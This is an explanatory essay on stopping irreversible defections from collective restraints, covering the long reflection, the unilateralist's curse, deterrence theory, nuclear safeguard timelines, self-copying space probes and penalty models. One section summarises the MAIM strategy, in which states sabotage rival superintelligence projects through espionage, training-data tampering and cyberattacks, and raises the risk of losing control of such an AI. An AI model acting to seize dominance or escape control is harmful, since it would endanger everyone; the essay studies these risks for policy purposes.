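# Punishment or prevention: stopping acts that cannot be undone

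## Acts that cannot be undone and two ways to stop them

An irreversible defection is an act that breaks a collective restraint and whose main effects nobody can later undo. The restraint may be a treaty, a law, a scientific moratorium or an informal understanding. Examples can include releasing a self-spreading organism into the wild, or launching a settlement of deep space while humanity has agreed to wait. Acquiring a nuclear weapon is a less clear example, since South Africa built a small arsenal and later dismantled it. Irreversibility comes in degrees, and the difficulty and expense of reversing an act often matter as much as whether reversal is physically possible.

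A community can respond to such acts before or after they are complete. An ex post sanction is a cost imposed after the act, such as prison, damages, trade sanctions or loss of reputation. Ex ante prevention is any measure that stops the act before it is complete, such as locking a pharmacy's opioid cabinet. Societies use both against most crimes and can tolerate some failures of each, because they survive the occasional robbery and can punish the robber. With an irreversible act, one failure may be enough to lose whatever the restraint protected.

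### The long reflection

The long reflection, one of the most demanding restraints yet proposed, is a period in which humanity would avoid irreversible choices while it works out what to value. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) makes it the second phase of a three-part plan, which the online commentary *What is existential security* quotes at length. Humanity would first reach "existential security", meaning that the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It would then reflect, and only afterwards start to realise its potential.

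*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill describes the middle phase. In one, he imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without moving to the stars and with as little as possible locked in. In another, the period is a million years. Aristotle defended slavery even though he was clever and morally serious, and MacAskill argues for a long debate because he thinks people today probably hold views that are just as badly wrong. For a civilisation that may last billions of years, 10,000 years of thought would be like the few minutes a person might spend before choosing a career.

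The plan fails if a single capable party refuses to wait, because the others cannot keep the future open once someone has begun to determine it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) discusses two steps that humanity might want to delay. One is a grab for the unclaimed resources of the solar system. The Sun gives off roughly a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, and turn a temporary technical lead into permanent superiority. The other is travel beyond the solar system, where nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use are located. *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), by a philosopher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Caleb, adds the launch of probes carrying microbes to seed life around distant stars, and of von Neumann probes, which build copies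 of themselves from the material they find. Because a von Neumann probe copies itself, it needs no second launch, and nothing sent later at the same speed will catch it.

The longer the wait, the more likely it is that somebody will break the agreement. Ord points out that a constant existential risk of 1% per century would give humanity only about 100 more centuries on average. Similarly, if the chance that somebody breaks the agreement is 1% per century, a reflection of 10,000 years has about a 37% chance of running its full term.

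The forum's reference entry *Long reflection* records a more basic objection from critics, that removing nearly all existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and human enhancement, which the reflection is supposed to leave open. Creating an institution strong enough to hold everyone back for 10,000 years would surely be one of those decisions. Forethought suggests more modest restraints, though somebody would still have to enforce them: laws that lapse unless legislators renew them, limits that begin only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's, or a treaty clause that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement.

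### Why the typical defector may be sincere

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that a restraint can fail even when no one is an opportunist. Suppose that each of several actors could take a step that affects everyone, and that all of them care only about the common good. Each estimates the step's net benefit, and honest errors make some estimates too high and others too low. If the step is in fact harmful, most of the actors will probably see this and hold back, but the step will happen if even one actor seriously overestimates its value. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will make that mistake. In the paper's numerical model, a handful of actors is enough to make the danger large.

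The unilateralist's curse occurs when any one of many well-meaning actors can take an action alone, so the action happens more often than it should. This can happen even if nobody's judgement is biased towards acting and the group's average opinion is accurate, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone.

The paper's hypothetical case is geoengineering. Twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air, nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. A historical case is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 and reportedly expected that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They became the country's most hated pest. New Zealand farmers also acted unilaterally, but to kill rabbits, when they illegally spread a rabbit-killing virus in 1997. With gene drives, which make a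 chosen gene pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of half, a person can act unilaterally by releasing the altered organism or by publishing the instructions for making it.

Of all the people who could act, the one who does is the one with the highest estimate of the benefits. An enforcer should therefore expect to meet people who are sincere and unusually confident, and who may know that their peers disagree. It does not follow that they would go to prison for acting. Committed actors, meaning people who expect the penalty and are willing to bear it for the sake of a value, are a narrower group, since a person can be sure that a release would save lives and still fear a long sentence. The model also leaves out greed by design, although a race for the resources of the solar system would attract many greedy people.

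Bostrom and colleagues propose a voluntary remedy, the principle of conformity. People in such a situation should become less ready to act alone, by pooling their evidence, discounting their own optimism, or deferring to a law or a vote even when they privately disagree. This has worked at least once. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. But Bostrom and colleagues also imagine five countries preparing to vote on a geoengineering project when one of them is resolved to go ahead whatever the result. A norm of deference would not stop that country, so enforcement has to begin there.

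Lone dissenters are sometimes right, however. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that a vote that included the public might have backed Ellsberg. Irreversibility somewhat strengthens their argument, because a community that wrongly blocks an act can usually permit it later. But delay can also cause irreversible losses, as it could if people died of malaria while a gene drive that would have worked against the mosquitoes waited for approval.

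### Punishment, denial and capability

The usual vocabulary for discouraging an adversary comes from the Cold War. Strategists had tended to treat deterrence and defence separately. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, brought them into one framework and divided deterrence into two kinds. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty if the adversary carries it out. Deterrence by denial discourages it by making it unlikely to succeed or to benefit the adversary. At the time, the main threat of punishment was nuclear retaliation, while denial meant having enough troops in place to stop an invader from taking ground.

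Both work on the adversary's mind. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, stresses Snyder's point that deterrence acts on intentions, whereas defence reduces the capability to do harm. To compare the two kinds of deterrence, Yamashita borrows a simple formula from the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the would-be attacker believes that

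p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the attacker's cost, R is the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B is the benefit of the attack. A threat of punishment typically has a large R and a small p, because a defender may shrink from carrying out a terrible threat, above all when the other side can reply in kind. With denial, R is smaller, but p is high and the attacker can calculate the damage more easily.

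Denial and punishment overlap in practice, as Snyder accepted, since an army that blocks an invasion also inflicts losses on the invader. Di Lonardo, Kavakli and Tyson's *Denial and Punishment in Deterrence* describes the difference in terms that are easier to apply outside war: denial limits what an enemy can gain from an attack, and punishment comes after the attack. The threat of punishment has to deter the actor beforehand, through what the actor expects.

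*Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) describes some practical advantages of denial over punishment. A state can display its defences in an exercise, but it cannot easily display a willingness to punish. Denial also depends less on identifying who was responsible, and defences remain useful if the adversary attacks anyway. This last advantage probably matters most for irreversible acts, because a threat of punishment that has failed to deter someone does nothing to stop the act in progress.

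Capability denial, unlike both kinds of deterrence, removes the materials, tools, access or knowledge that the act requires, whether or not the actor is discouraged. Zilincik and Sweijs call its military form "capability elimination" and argue that strategists should study denial in its own right instead of treating it as a branch of deterrence. Their examples include the Allied commando attacks on heavy-water plants to hold back the Nazi nuclear programme, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities. Outside war, licensing, locked storage or a decision not to publish can serve the same purpose.

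The gene drive shows how the three differ. A prison term for unauthorised release is deterrence by punishment. A well-publicised stock of a second organism that could halt the drive is deterrence by denial, and it discourages only people who have heard of it and believe it would work. Keeping the altered insects in a secure laboratory is capability denial. It stops even someone who is certain of being right and indifferent to prison, as long as they cannot get or make the insects elsewhere.

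Removal may be temporary, though. Zilincik and Sweijs describe how Israel repeatedly strikes Hamas's weapons as the group rearms. Observers call this policy "mowing the grass", and it aims at temporary relief, leaving the conflict unresolved. Such capability denial delays the adversary, and its value depends on how long the adversary takes to rebuild.

### What irreversibility takes away from punishment

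Legal systems impose sanctions on offenders for several reasons at once. Deterrence discourages both the offender and everyone who hears of the case from committing future offenses. Incapacitation, usually by imprisonment, keeps the offender from reoffending. Compensation makes the offender make up for the victim's loss, mostly through civil damages. Retribution gives offenders what they deserve, whatever the effect on future conduct.

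Compensation works less well when an act cannot be undone. A court can order a person who released an invasive species to pay the affected farmers, and the money may help them, but it does not restore the earlier ecosystem. If the loss falls on future generations or on everyone alive, there may be no suitable recipient for the money and no amount that would repair the harm.

Incapacitation loses most of its purpose when one act is enough to cause the harm. Prison protects the public from a burglar by preventing the next burglary, but if Australia had jailed Austin in 1860, the rabbits would have kept breeding. Rehabilitation has the same limit because it also concerns the offender's next act. Confinement still makes sense if the first attempt failed or if the person knows how to make something worse.

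People can still deserve retribution for an act that cannot be undone, and a larger harm may strengthen the moral demand for it. But retribution requires a living offender within reach and a working authority to judge them. A settlement fleet that has left the solar system is out of reach, and a country that has secured permanent superiority may be too strong for anyone to punish. The worst acts may leave no courts to judge the offender, and possibly no people.

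That leaves punishment relying almost entirely on deterrence, under worse conditions than usual. A penalty that stops nine out of ten would-be burglars is a great success, but the same rate would be a failure against ten people who might each release the same self-spreading organism, because one release may spread as far as ten. People also ordinarily learn that the threat of punishment is real from a steady supply of past convictions. There are none for an act that can happen only once, and the threat may never be tested a second time.

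### The questions an enforcer must answer

Someone who has to design or judge the enforcement of a restraint can take the questions in this order:

1. How much time separates the first detectable sign of an attempt from its completion? If it is too short for anyone to step in, the enforcer must rely on threats made in advance or on removing the means early.
2. Could any available penalty outweigh what the actor expects to achieve, given the chance of escaping it?
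3. Would anyone really impose that penalty once the act was done, and does the actor believe so?
4. How well have comparable threats worked against criminals and against states seeking nuclear weapons?
5. Is the likely defector someone who would accept the penalty, and could an enforcer tell beforehand?
6. Can liability, compulsory insurance or the fear of a ruined reputation do part of the job?
7. If threats are not enough, which material, tool or piece of knowledge can the enforcer withhold, and will a blocked actor find another route?
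8. If the act happens anyway, how much of the damage can people still contain or reverse?
9. What errors and abuses would prevention bring with it, and which combination of sanctions and prevention is worth that price?

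## Working out how much time there is to intervene

How long an enforcer has to stop an act depends partly on what the act would make permanent. A physical spread, such as that of rabbits in Australia, starts small, so people who notice it early may still be able to kill the animals. Knowledge spreads by copying, so once a few strangers have downloaded the instructions for a gene drive, nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted. A shift of power becomes permanent when the actor is too strong for anyone to reverse it, as a country that captured much of the Sun's energy might be. An act can also take away future choices without doing visible damage. Once settlers live on a distant planet, humanity can no longer decide to leave that planet alone, even if they harm nobody on Earth.

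One act may have several of these effects at different speeds. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, but its engineers still knew how to build them. Some acts are also quick to commit but take years to have their full effect. Austin could release a dozen rabbits in an afternoon, but it took much longer for them to become too numerous to eradicate. An enforcer should therefore measure the time until the loss that the restraint is meant to prevent, not the time until the act.

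### Comparing the times

An enforcer can stop an act only if

detection time + decision time + response time < completion time

Detection time runs from the actor's first step until the enforcer notices. Decision time is how long the authorities take to agree on what to do, and response time is how long they take to do it. Suppose a project needs 90 days and inspectors notice it after 40. The response window, meaning the time between detecting an attempt and its completion, is 50 days. If governments take two months to agree on a raid, they will be too late, even if the raid itself would take an hour.

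The enforcer can gain time by watching for earlier signs, agreeing on a response in advance or making the act take longer. The actor can reduce that time by working in secret, or by finishing all the legal preparations first so that the forbidden part is short.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has quantified this problem. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. "Conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The 2001 edition also listed timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting that a state has diverted material.

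| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as an oxide or other unirradiated compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

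The conversion times assume that a state has already built all the facilities it needs, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Even so, for the most dangerous material, the goals allow more time than conversion takes. A state this well prepared that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish making the bomb's plutonium parts about three weeks before the next one. After that inspection, governments would still have to decide what to do.

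Inspectors can also miss a diversion. For checks that account for material, the 2001 edition set the detection probability at 90% for a "high" level of assurance and 20% for a "low" one. If inspectors had an independent 20% chance of noticing a diversion at each monthly visit, they would take five months on average to notice it. The IAEA allowed longer detection times in states where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. This saves effort but relies on that conclusion staying true.

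Iran's nuclear programme shows how short the time to intervene can become. Zimmt, in *The Second Imposed War*, estimates that on the eve of the June 2025 war Iran could have enriched its existing uranium to weapons grade (90%) less than two weeks after deciding to do so. Just Security's *Why War?* reports a US intelligence assessment from May 2025 that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough uranium for a single weapon. With monthly inspections, Iran could have started and finished the enrichment between two visits.

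A bomb would have taken longer. Zimmt thinks that Iran was probably only a few months from a first, basic nuclear capability. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*, from December 2024, gives several months to more than a year for a warhead on a missile or other delivery system. The estimate to use depends on what the enforcer can still see and reach. Inspectors can watch enrichment at a known plant, but a state can move the finished uranium and do the remaining work in small, scattered workshops. Zimmt suggests that university chemistry laboratories could convert the uranium to metal, and that 100 to 200 advanced centrifuges at a hidden site might complete the enrichment in several weeks. An enforcer who would struggle to find such sites should plan around the shorter estimate.

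However, Iran's leader had not ordered a rush to build a bomb, apparently because he feared a war with Israel and the United States. Deterrence can therefore work even when the window is very short, if the actor expects a violent response before the weapon is ready. Iran was attacked anyway. The attack badly damaged its enrichment plants, but Zimmt believes it increased Iran's desire for a weapon.

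### Probes that nobody could catch

At the other extreme, an act may leave no time to respond once it has begun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how humanity could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. In their scheme, automated factories take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power launchers that accelerate the probes to between 50% and 99% of the speed of light. If each probe carries a 30-gram copying machine, even the design that uses the most energy needs only about six hours of the swarm's output.

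A short calculation shows why pursuit is hopeless. Suppose that a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light and a pursuer leaves one year later at 99.9%. As measured from Earth, the pursuer catches up after

0.99 / (0.999 − 0.99) = 110 years

By then the probe could have reached any of the thousands of stars within about 110 light years. For more distant targets, the expansion of the universe can make the escape permanent. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a group that heads for the edge of the universe so fast that, by the time anyone works out which direction it took, nobody can catch it. They think this is more plausible for a civilisation that already occupies several star systems. A group could also send probes in so many directions that its pursuers would inevitably miss some.

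The people they have in mind include utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe, space enthusiasts, certain religious groups and people fleeing oppression. Many would be sincere, as Bostrom and colleagues' model of unilateral action would predict. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant civilisation could best stop them by sending "police probes" to most of the universe first. That would be a strange way to protect a long reflection, because sending the probes would itself be an enormous and probably irreversible act of expansion.

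An enforcer would do better to intervene before the launch. Dismantling a planet takes decades and would be hard to hide, but only someone who wanted to reach every galaxy would need to do it. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the kinetic energy of a five-kilogram probe at 99% of the speed of light is less than 1% of the energy humanity now uses in a year. A group that wanted to send only a few probes might therefore give much less warning.

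These figures depend heavily on how a probe slows down on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that stopping a 30-gram machine from 80% of the speed of light requires a starting mass of about 200 grams with antimatter fuel, 14 tonnes with nuclear fusion and 32 million tonnes with fission. The online commentary *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe’s Mass* reports Oliver Habryka's concern that they may have assumed unreasonably efficient rockets, and adds that the answer could determine whether space settlement is affordable. If Habryka is right, launches will need larger and more conspicuous preparations, which will give enforcers more warning.

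### When nobody knows the point of no return

An enforcer can compare the times only if it knows roughly when the act becomes irreversible. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, study what to do when nobody knows. In their model, an activity such as burning fossil fuels brings benefits now, but once its accumulated total passes a tipping point, society faces a constant risk of catastrophe. Society may have passed the tipping point before the start, or the tipping point may be at a known, higher level. Nobody can tell which unless the catastrophe happens or the total reaches that higher level.

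Time without a catastrophe is reassuring, but only slowly. Let q be the initial probability that society has already passed the tipping point, and Δ the yearly risk of catastrophe if it has. After t years of survival, the probability falls to

q·e^(−Δt) / (1 − q + q·e^(−Δt))

If the initial probability q that the danger is present is 50%, and a danger that is present has a 2% chance of causing harm each year, then after 50 years without harm there is still about a 27% chance that the danger has been present all along.

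Guillouet and Martimort then suppose that a series of short-lived governments makes the decisions, and that each new government ignores the evidence from past survival. Governments that are too pessimistic act too recklessly. They believe society has probably passed the tipping point already, so they see less reason to hold back, because in the model further activity past that point does not increase the danger. A limit on early activity then helps, at least when the possible tipping point ahead is either very near or very far away. If governments are too optimistic, the same reasoning can favour a minimum level of activity instead.

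The result applies better to gradual processes, such as emissions or repeated small releases of an organism, than to a single launch. For such processes, an enforcer who cannot count back from a real deadline may have to set an early, artificial one.

### Punishing preparation

When the final act is too fast to interrupt, the law can prohibit a precursor act, a detectable preparatory step that a community can punish before the harm occurs. The IAEA analyses nuclear programmes as series of such steps, which it calls "acquisition paths". In one of its examples, a state diverts spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and converts the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. Similarly, a country could make it a crime to breed gene-drive mosquitoes outside a licensed laboratory, whether or not the breeder intended to release them.

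In *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, Shavell (1990) gives an economic argument for punishing failed attempts. This raises the chance that an offender will face a sanction, and costs less than trying to catch more of the people who succeed. Suppose the police catch everyone who attempts a crime, one attempt in ten causes the harm, and the penalty is ten years in prison. A person considering an attempt can then expect an average of one year in prison if courts punish only successful attempts, and ten years if they punish all attempts equally.

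Shavell argues that a court with full information can calculate the potential harm and punish an attempt as severely as the completed act. A court that knows less should also estimate how likely the attempt was to succeed. In a case of unauthorised gene-drive breeding, the court would ask how far the organism could have spread and how close it came to escaping.

The case for punishing attempts is stronger when the completed act is irreversible, because a successful offender may be beyond anyone's reach. Jailing someone who has built a probe, before they launch it, may also prevent the launch, even if they never feared prison. This works only if the law prohibits a step that comes early enough and that the actor cannot skip. It should also be a step that people seldom take for innocent reasons, or the law will mostly punish researchers.

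Prohibiting a precursor act is different from prepunishment, which means punishing people for a crime that someone predicts they would commit later. Greene, in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, argues that prepunishment does not deter crime, at least in the usual sense. Philosophers have mostly assumed that it deters as well as ordinary punishment does, and have objected to it as unjust.

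Greene imagines a company that lets its employees collect their own pay from a vault every Friday. Each Monday it predicts, very reliably, who would steal, and fires them. An employee who is still there on Friday knows they are safe, because nothing they do in the vault can change Monday's prediction. Someone who would never steal if there were the slightest risk of punishment now has no reason not to. The company foresees this and fires that person on Monday. The policy therefore removes everyone who would steal if there were no threat of punishment, including many whom an ordinary threat would have kept honest.

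The problem remains when a society uses both methods. Suppose predictors catch 80% of would-be thieves before the theft, and the police catch 10% of the rest afterward. In total, 82% of those willing to steal are punished, but a person already in the vault faces only a 10% risk of being caught. If the percentages are reversed, the total is still 82%, but the person in the vault faces an 80% risk and has a good reason not to take the money.

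People could still respond to a threat of prepunishment by changing what they want or making sure they never have the opportunity. Greene therefore suggests that a prediction should count only once the person has taken a "substantial step", such as buying a gun for a murder. The threat can then deter people from taking that step, much as a law against a precursor act does. Greene notes that some proposed decision theories would tell a rational person to resist temptation even in the vault. He also accepts that preventing harm may sometimes justify prepunishment despite its poor deterrent effect. This justification matters more for irreversible acts, but an enforcer who wants only to prevent the harm can often lock up the materials instead of the person.

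### Sabotaging a rival before it finishes

States have no police force above them, but their rivals can try to stop a dangerous project before it is complete. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply this idea to superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled such an AI might gain permanent dominance, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everyone. Other states lose either way, so they have a strong reason to sabotage the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

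They set out a ladder of possible attacks that begins with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. The next rungs are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. In Snyder's terms, threatening to wreck the project is deterrence by denial, while threatening the rival's other assets is deterrence by punishment.

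Covert sabotage is hard to place in this scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that AI training is unpredictable, because the victim may mistake an attack for an ordinary failure. But they also argue that each side must know that the other is ready to attack. An attack that nobody recognises achieves capability denial by delaying the project, but it gives nobody a reason to expect another.

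MAIM also depends on rivals noticing the project in time. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but the decisive step might be a better algorithm, or a decision to hand the research over to AI systems, inside a building that looks the same as before. Rivals could then have little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. If a rival needed three months to detect the project, decide what to do and respond, its opponent would by then have made two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace.

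Hendrycks and colleagues argue that spying on AI developers is easy, since one unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software would be enough at most companies. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was building a dangerous model, though they call this idea speculative. A secret government project would presumably be harder to spy on than a company, and inspectors could visit only the sites they knew about.

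Rivals must also agree on which projects justify an attack. If the threshold is too low, states will sabotage ordinary commercial services, and if it is too high, they will act too late. A state could also advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues call defining thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning that it has no purely technical solution and needs continual adjustment. They want states to spell out the ladder of responses in advance and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday ones. This would reduce misunderstandings, but a state determined to cross the line gradually could still exploit any vagueness about where the line is.

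*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down, but objects that it threatens military escalation. If AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the paper argues, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that such hardening is impractical. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would leave the site open to sabotage during construction. They propose agreements not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, and want large data centres built far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

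These measures would make an accidental war less likely and a war over AI less deadly. They offer less protection against a government that believes it can gain permanent superiority, since it might accept the cost and delay of building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope states will use the time to develop ways of verifying each other's projects, partly because AI development may eventually need fewer chips and become less centralised, which would leave rivals with fewer large sites to watch or attack.

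## Calculating whether any penalty could deter

When nobody can stop an act in time, the enforcer has to rely on the actor's fear of a later penalty. Economists usually calculate whether that fear is enough with a method that Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, applied to everything from jaywalking to murder. A person commits an offence if they expect to get more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. For a self-interested actor who neither seeks nor avoids risk, the threat works when

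p·f > g

where p is the probability of punishment, f is how bad the penalty is for the actor, and g is what the actor gains compared with the next best option. If an act is worth $1 million to someone who has a one in five chance of being punished, the penalty must be worse than losing $5 million.

Becker writes that if deterrence were the only aim, the authorities could bring p close to 1, set f above the gain and reduce offences "almost at will". They don't because police, trials and prisons are expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give the standard formula for a fine as the harm divided by the probability of detection. Someone who faces that fine will offend only if their gain exceeds the harm, and economists accept such offences. The formula suits an irreversible defection badly, because a sincere actor believes that the benefits exceed the harm, and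 the community adopted the restraint so that no individual would make that judgement alone.

### What limits the probability and the penalty

A fine cannot take more than the offender owns, so some people are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay what they owe. A longer prison sentence can deter more, but forty years usually frightens someone less than twice as much as twenty. The first years may be the worst, because of the stigma and the brutality of prison life, and people care less about years that are far away.

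The probability of punishment has limits too, because detection costs money and courts make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell show that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence just as acquitting guilty ones does, because people gain less by obeying the law if they may be punished anyway. If courts acquit 20% of the guilty people brought before them and convict 10% of the innocent, the incentive to obey is 30% weaker than it would be if courts made no mistakes.

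An irreversible act can also make punishment impossible. The probability of punishment, p, is the product of three probabilities: that someone identifies the offender, that a court still exists and can reach them, and that the court is willing to punish. If these are 90%, 50% and 80%, p is 36%. If the act puts the offender out of reach or leaves no courts, the second probability is zero, which makes p zero.

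One solution, as with precursor acts, is to punish the danger before the harm occurs. *Endangering Humanity* proposes an international crime of "postericide", which covers intentional or reckless systematic conduct that is "fit to bring about near human extinction". Penalties for creating a danger can also be smaller than penalties for causing the harm. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. If detection were certain, a $100 million fine on everyone who started such a project would deter a risk-neutral actor as effectively as a $10 billion fine for the damage itself, which few people could pay.

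However, the court would have to estimate the 1%, and there may be no past cases to estimate it from. The legislature would also have to set the sentence for preparing the act below the maximum. Otherwise, someone who has finished preparing faces no further penalty for going ahead. Polinsky and Shavell discuss the same problem with kidnappers, who need a reason not to kill their victims.

### When the actor wants to benefit others

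An altruist's gain is the good that the act would do for other people. Let q be the actor's own probability that the act is good, G the value it would add if it is, and L the value it would destroy if it is not. The actor goes ahead if

q·G − (1 − q)·L > p·f

or, after rearranging,

q > (L + p·f) / (G + L)

The penalty therefore works by raising the confidence the actor needs to act, and its effect shrinks as the stakes grow. Suppose an act would either save 1,000 lives or cost 1,000, and the actor values every life as much as their own. Without a penalty, they act if they are more than 50% confident that it will save lives. If the penalty is certain death, they must be more than 50.05% confident.

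When G is large, a person can decide to act without even being confident that the act will do good. If the act might save a million lives or cost 1,000, the same person would go ahead even if execution were certain and they were 99% sure that the act was harmful. People who expect an act to shape billions of years of history are in a similar position, and no penalty a court could impose would change their calculation.

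In practice, hardly anyone values strangers' lives as highly as their own. If the actor in the first example gives each stranger 1/500 of the weight, the 1,000 lives count for only two of their own, and a certain death penalty raises the confidence they need from 50% to 75%. But with a million lives at stake on either side, the same weighting brings the required confidence back down to about 50.03%. As the stakes grow, a penalty continues to deter only people whose concern stops growing at some point, so that they would risk no more for a million strangers than for a thousand. Many people seem to be like this, but those who break a restraint for the sake of the distant future may not be. Evidence on real committed actors is needed to determine how common such exceptions are.

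An enforcer can also reduce G. Becker compares the act with the actor's next best option, which for an irreversible act may be to wait for permission. If the actor believes that the community will eventually approve a good proposal, G includes only the benefit of acting sooner. That belief could persuade someone to wait a few decades to launch probes. It would be less persuasive to someone who wants to release a gene drive against malaria, since people would die during the delay, or to someone who would have to give up any hope of seeing the result because of a 10,000-year reflection.

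### A numerical illustration

The number of potential actors also matters. Suppose that an act has a true value of −1, so it is harmful. Each actor estimates its value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and proceeds if the estimate exceeds the expected penalty p·f, measured in the same units. The numbers are invented, but without a penalty the set-up is the same as one that Bostrom and colleagues use for the unilateralist's curse. The chance that at least one person acts is:

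| Expected penalty | 1 actor | 10 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 82% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 21% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 3.1% |

A penalty of 2 protects well against ten actors but badly against 1,000. The table is still fairly encouraging, because the required penalty rises by only about half when the number of actors rises a hundredfold. To keep the danger down to 1%, the enforcer needs an expected penalty of about 2.1 with ten actors and 3.3 with 1,000.

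That result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. If the errors follow a distribution with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), the chance that one of ten people defies a penalty of 2 rises from 1.3% to 6.7%. Under this distribution, keeping that chance to 1% requires a penalty of 4.9 with ten actors and nearly 27 with 1,000. Few legal systems could make their harshest penalty five times as severe when a technology became cheap enough for a thousand people to use.

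Fat tails are plausible for the acts that matter most. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that rare disasters leave little data, so people must rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists defended with safety reviews designed for ordinary projects. Wider disagreement makes defiance more likely even without fat tails. If the standard deviation of the normal errors doubles to 2, the chance that at least one of ten people defies a penalty of 2 is 50%.

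Shared errors have the opposite effect. Suppose half of the variance comes from a mistake everyone shares, perhaps because they all trust the same faulty computer model. With 1,000 actors and a penalty of 2, the chance that someone acts falls from 74% to about 17%. If the errors are entirely shared, 1,000 people are no more dangerous than one. But shared errors also make group decisions, the alternative to punishment, less reliable. If ten people with independent errors average their estimates, they wrongly approve the act less than 0.1% of the time. If half of the variance is shared, they wrongly approve it about 9% of the time.

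### Who is left after the penalty

A penalty reduces how many people act and also selects which people do, and one can argue that this selection is useful. Suppose half of all proposed acts have a value of +1 and half −1, with ten potential actors and independent normal errors as before. Without a penalty, someone carries out nearly all the good acts and 82% of the bad ones, so only 55% of the acts that happen are good. With a penalty of 2, someone still carries out 82% of the good acts but only 1.3% of the bad ones, so 98% of the acts that happen are good. Willingness to act despite a heavy penalty is probably a sign of strong evidence that the act is good.

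This argument assumes that everybody's judgement is equally good. Suppose nine of the ten people are careful, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the tenth is reckless, with a standard deviation of 3. If the act has a value of −1 and the penalty is 2, the chance that any of the careful people acts is about one in 100 million, while the chance that the reckless one acts is 16%. The penalty deters nearly everyone with good judgement, and a very high estimate is now mainly a sign of poor judgement.

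Penalties also fail to deter some people for reasons unrelated to their confidence. Someone with no career to lose has a lower f, and someone who wrongly expects to escape has a lower p. A respected biologist might give up a beneficial release because of a sentence that would not worry an isolated enthusiast. An enforcer who has already imposed a heavy penalty should therefore expect the people still willing to act to include the well-informed, the mistaken and the careless, and should not take their willingness to risk punishment as evidence that they are right.

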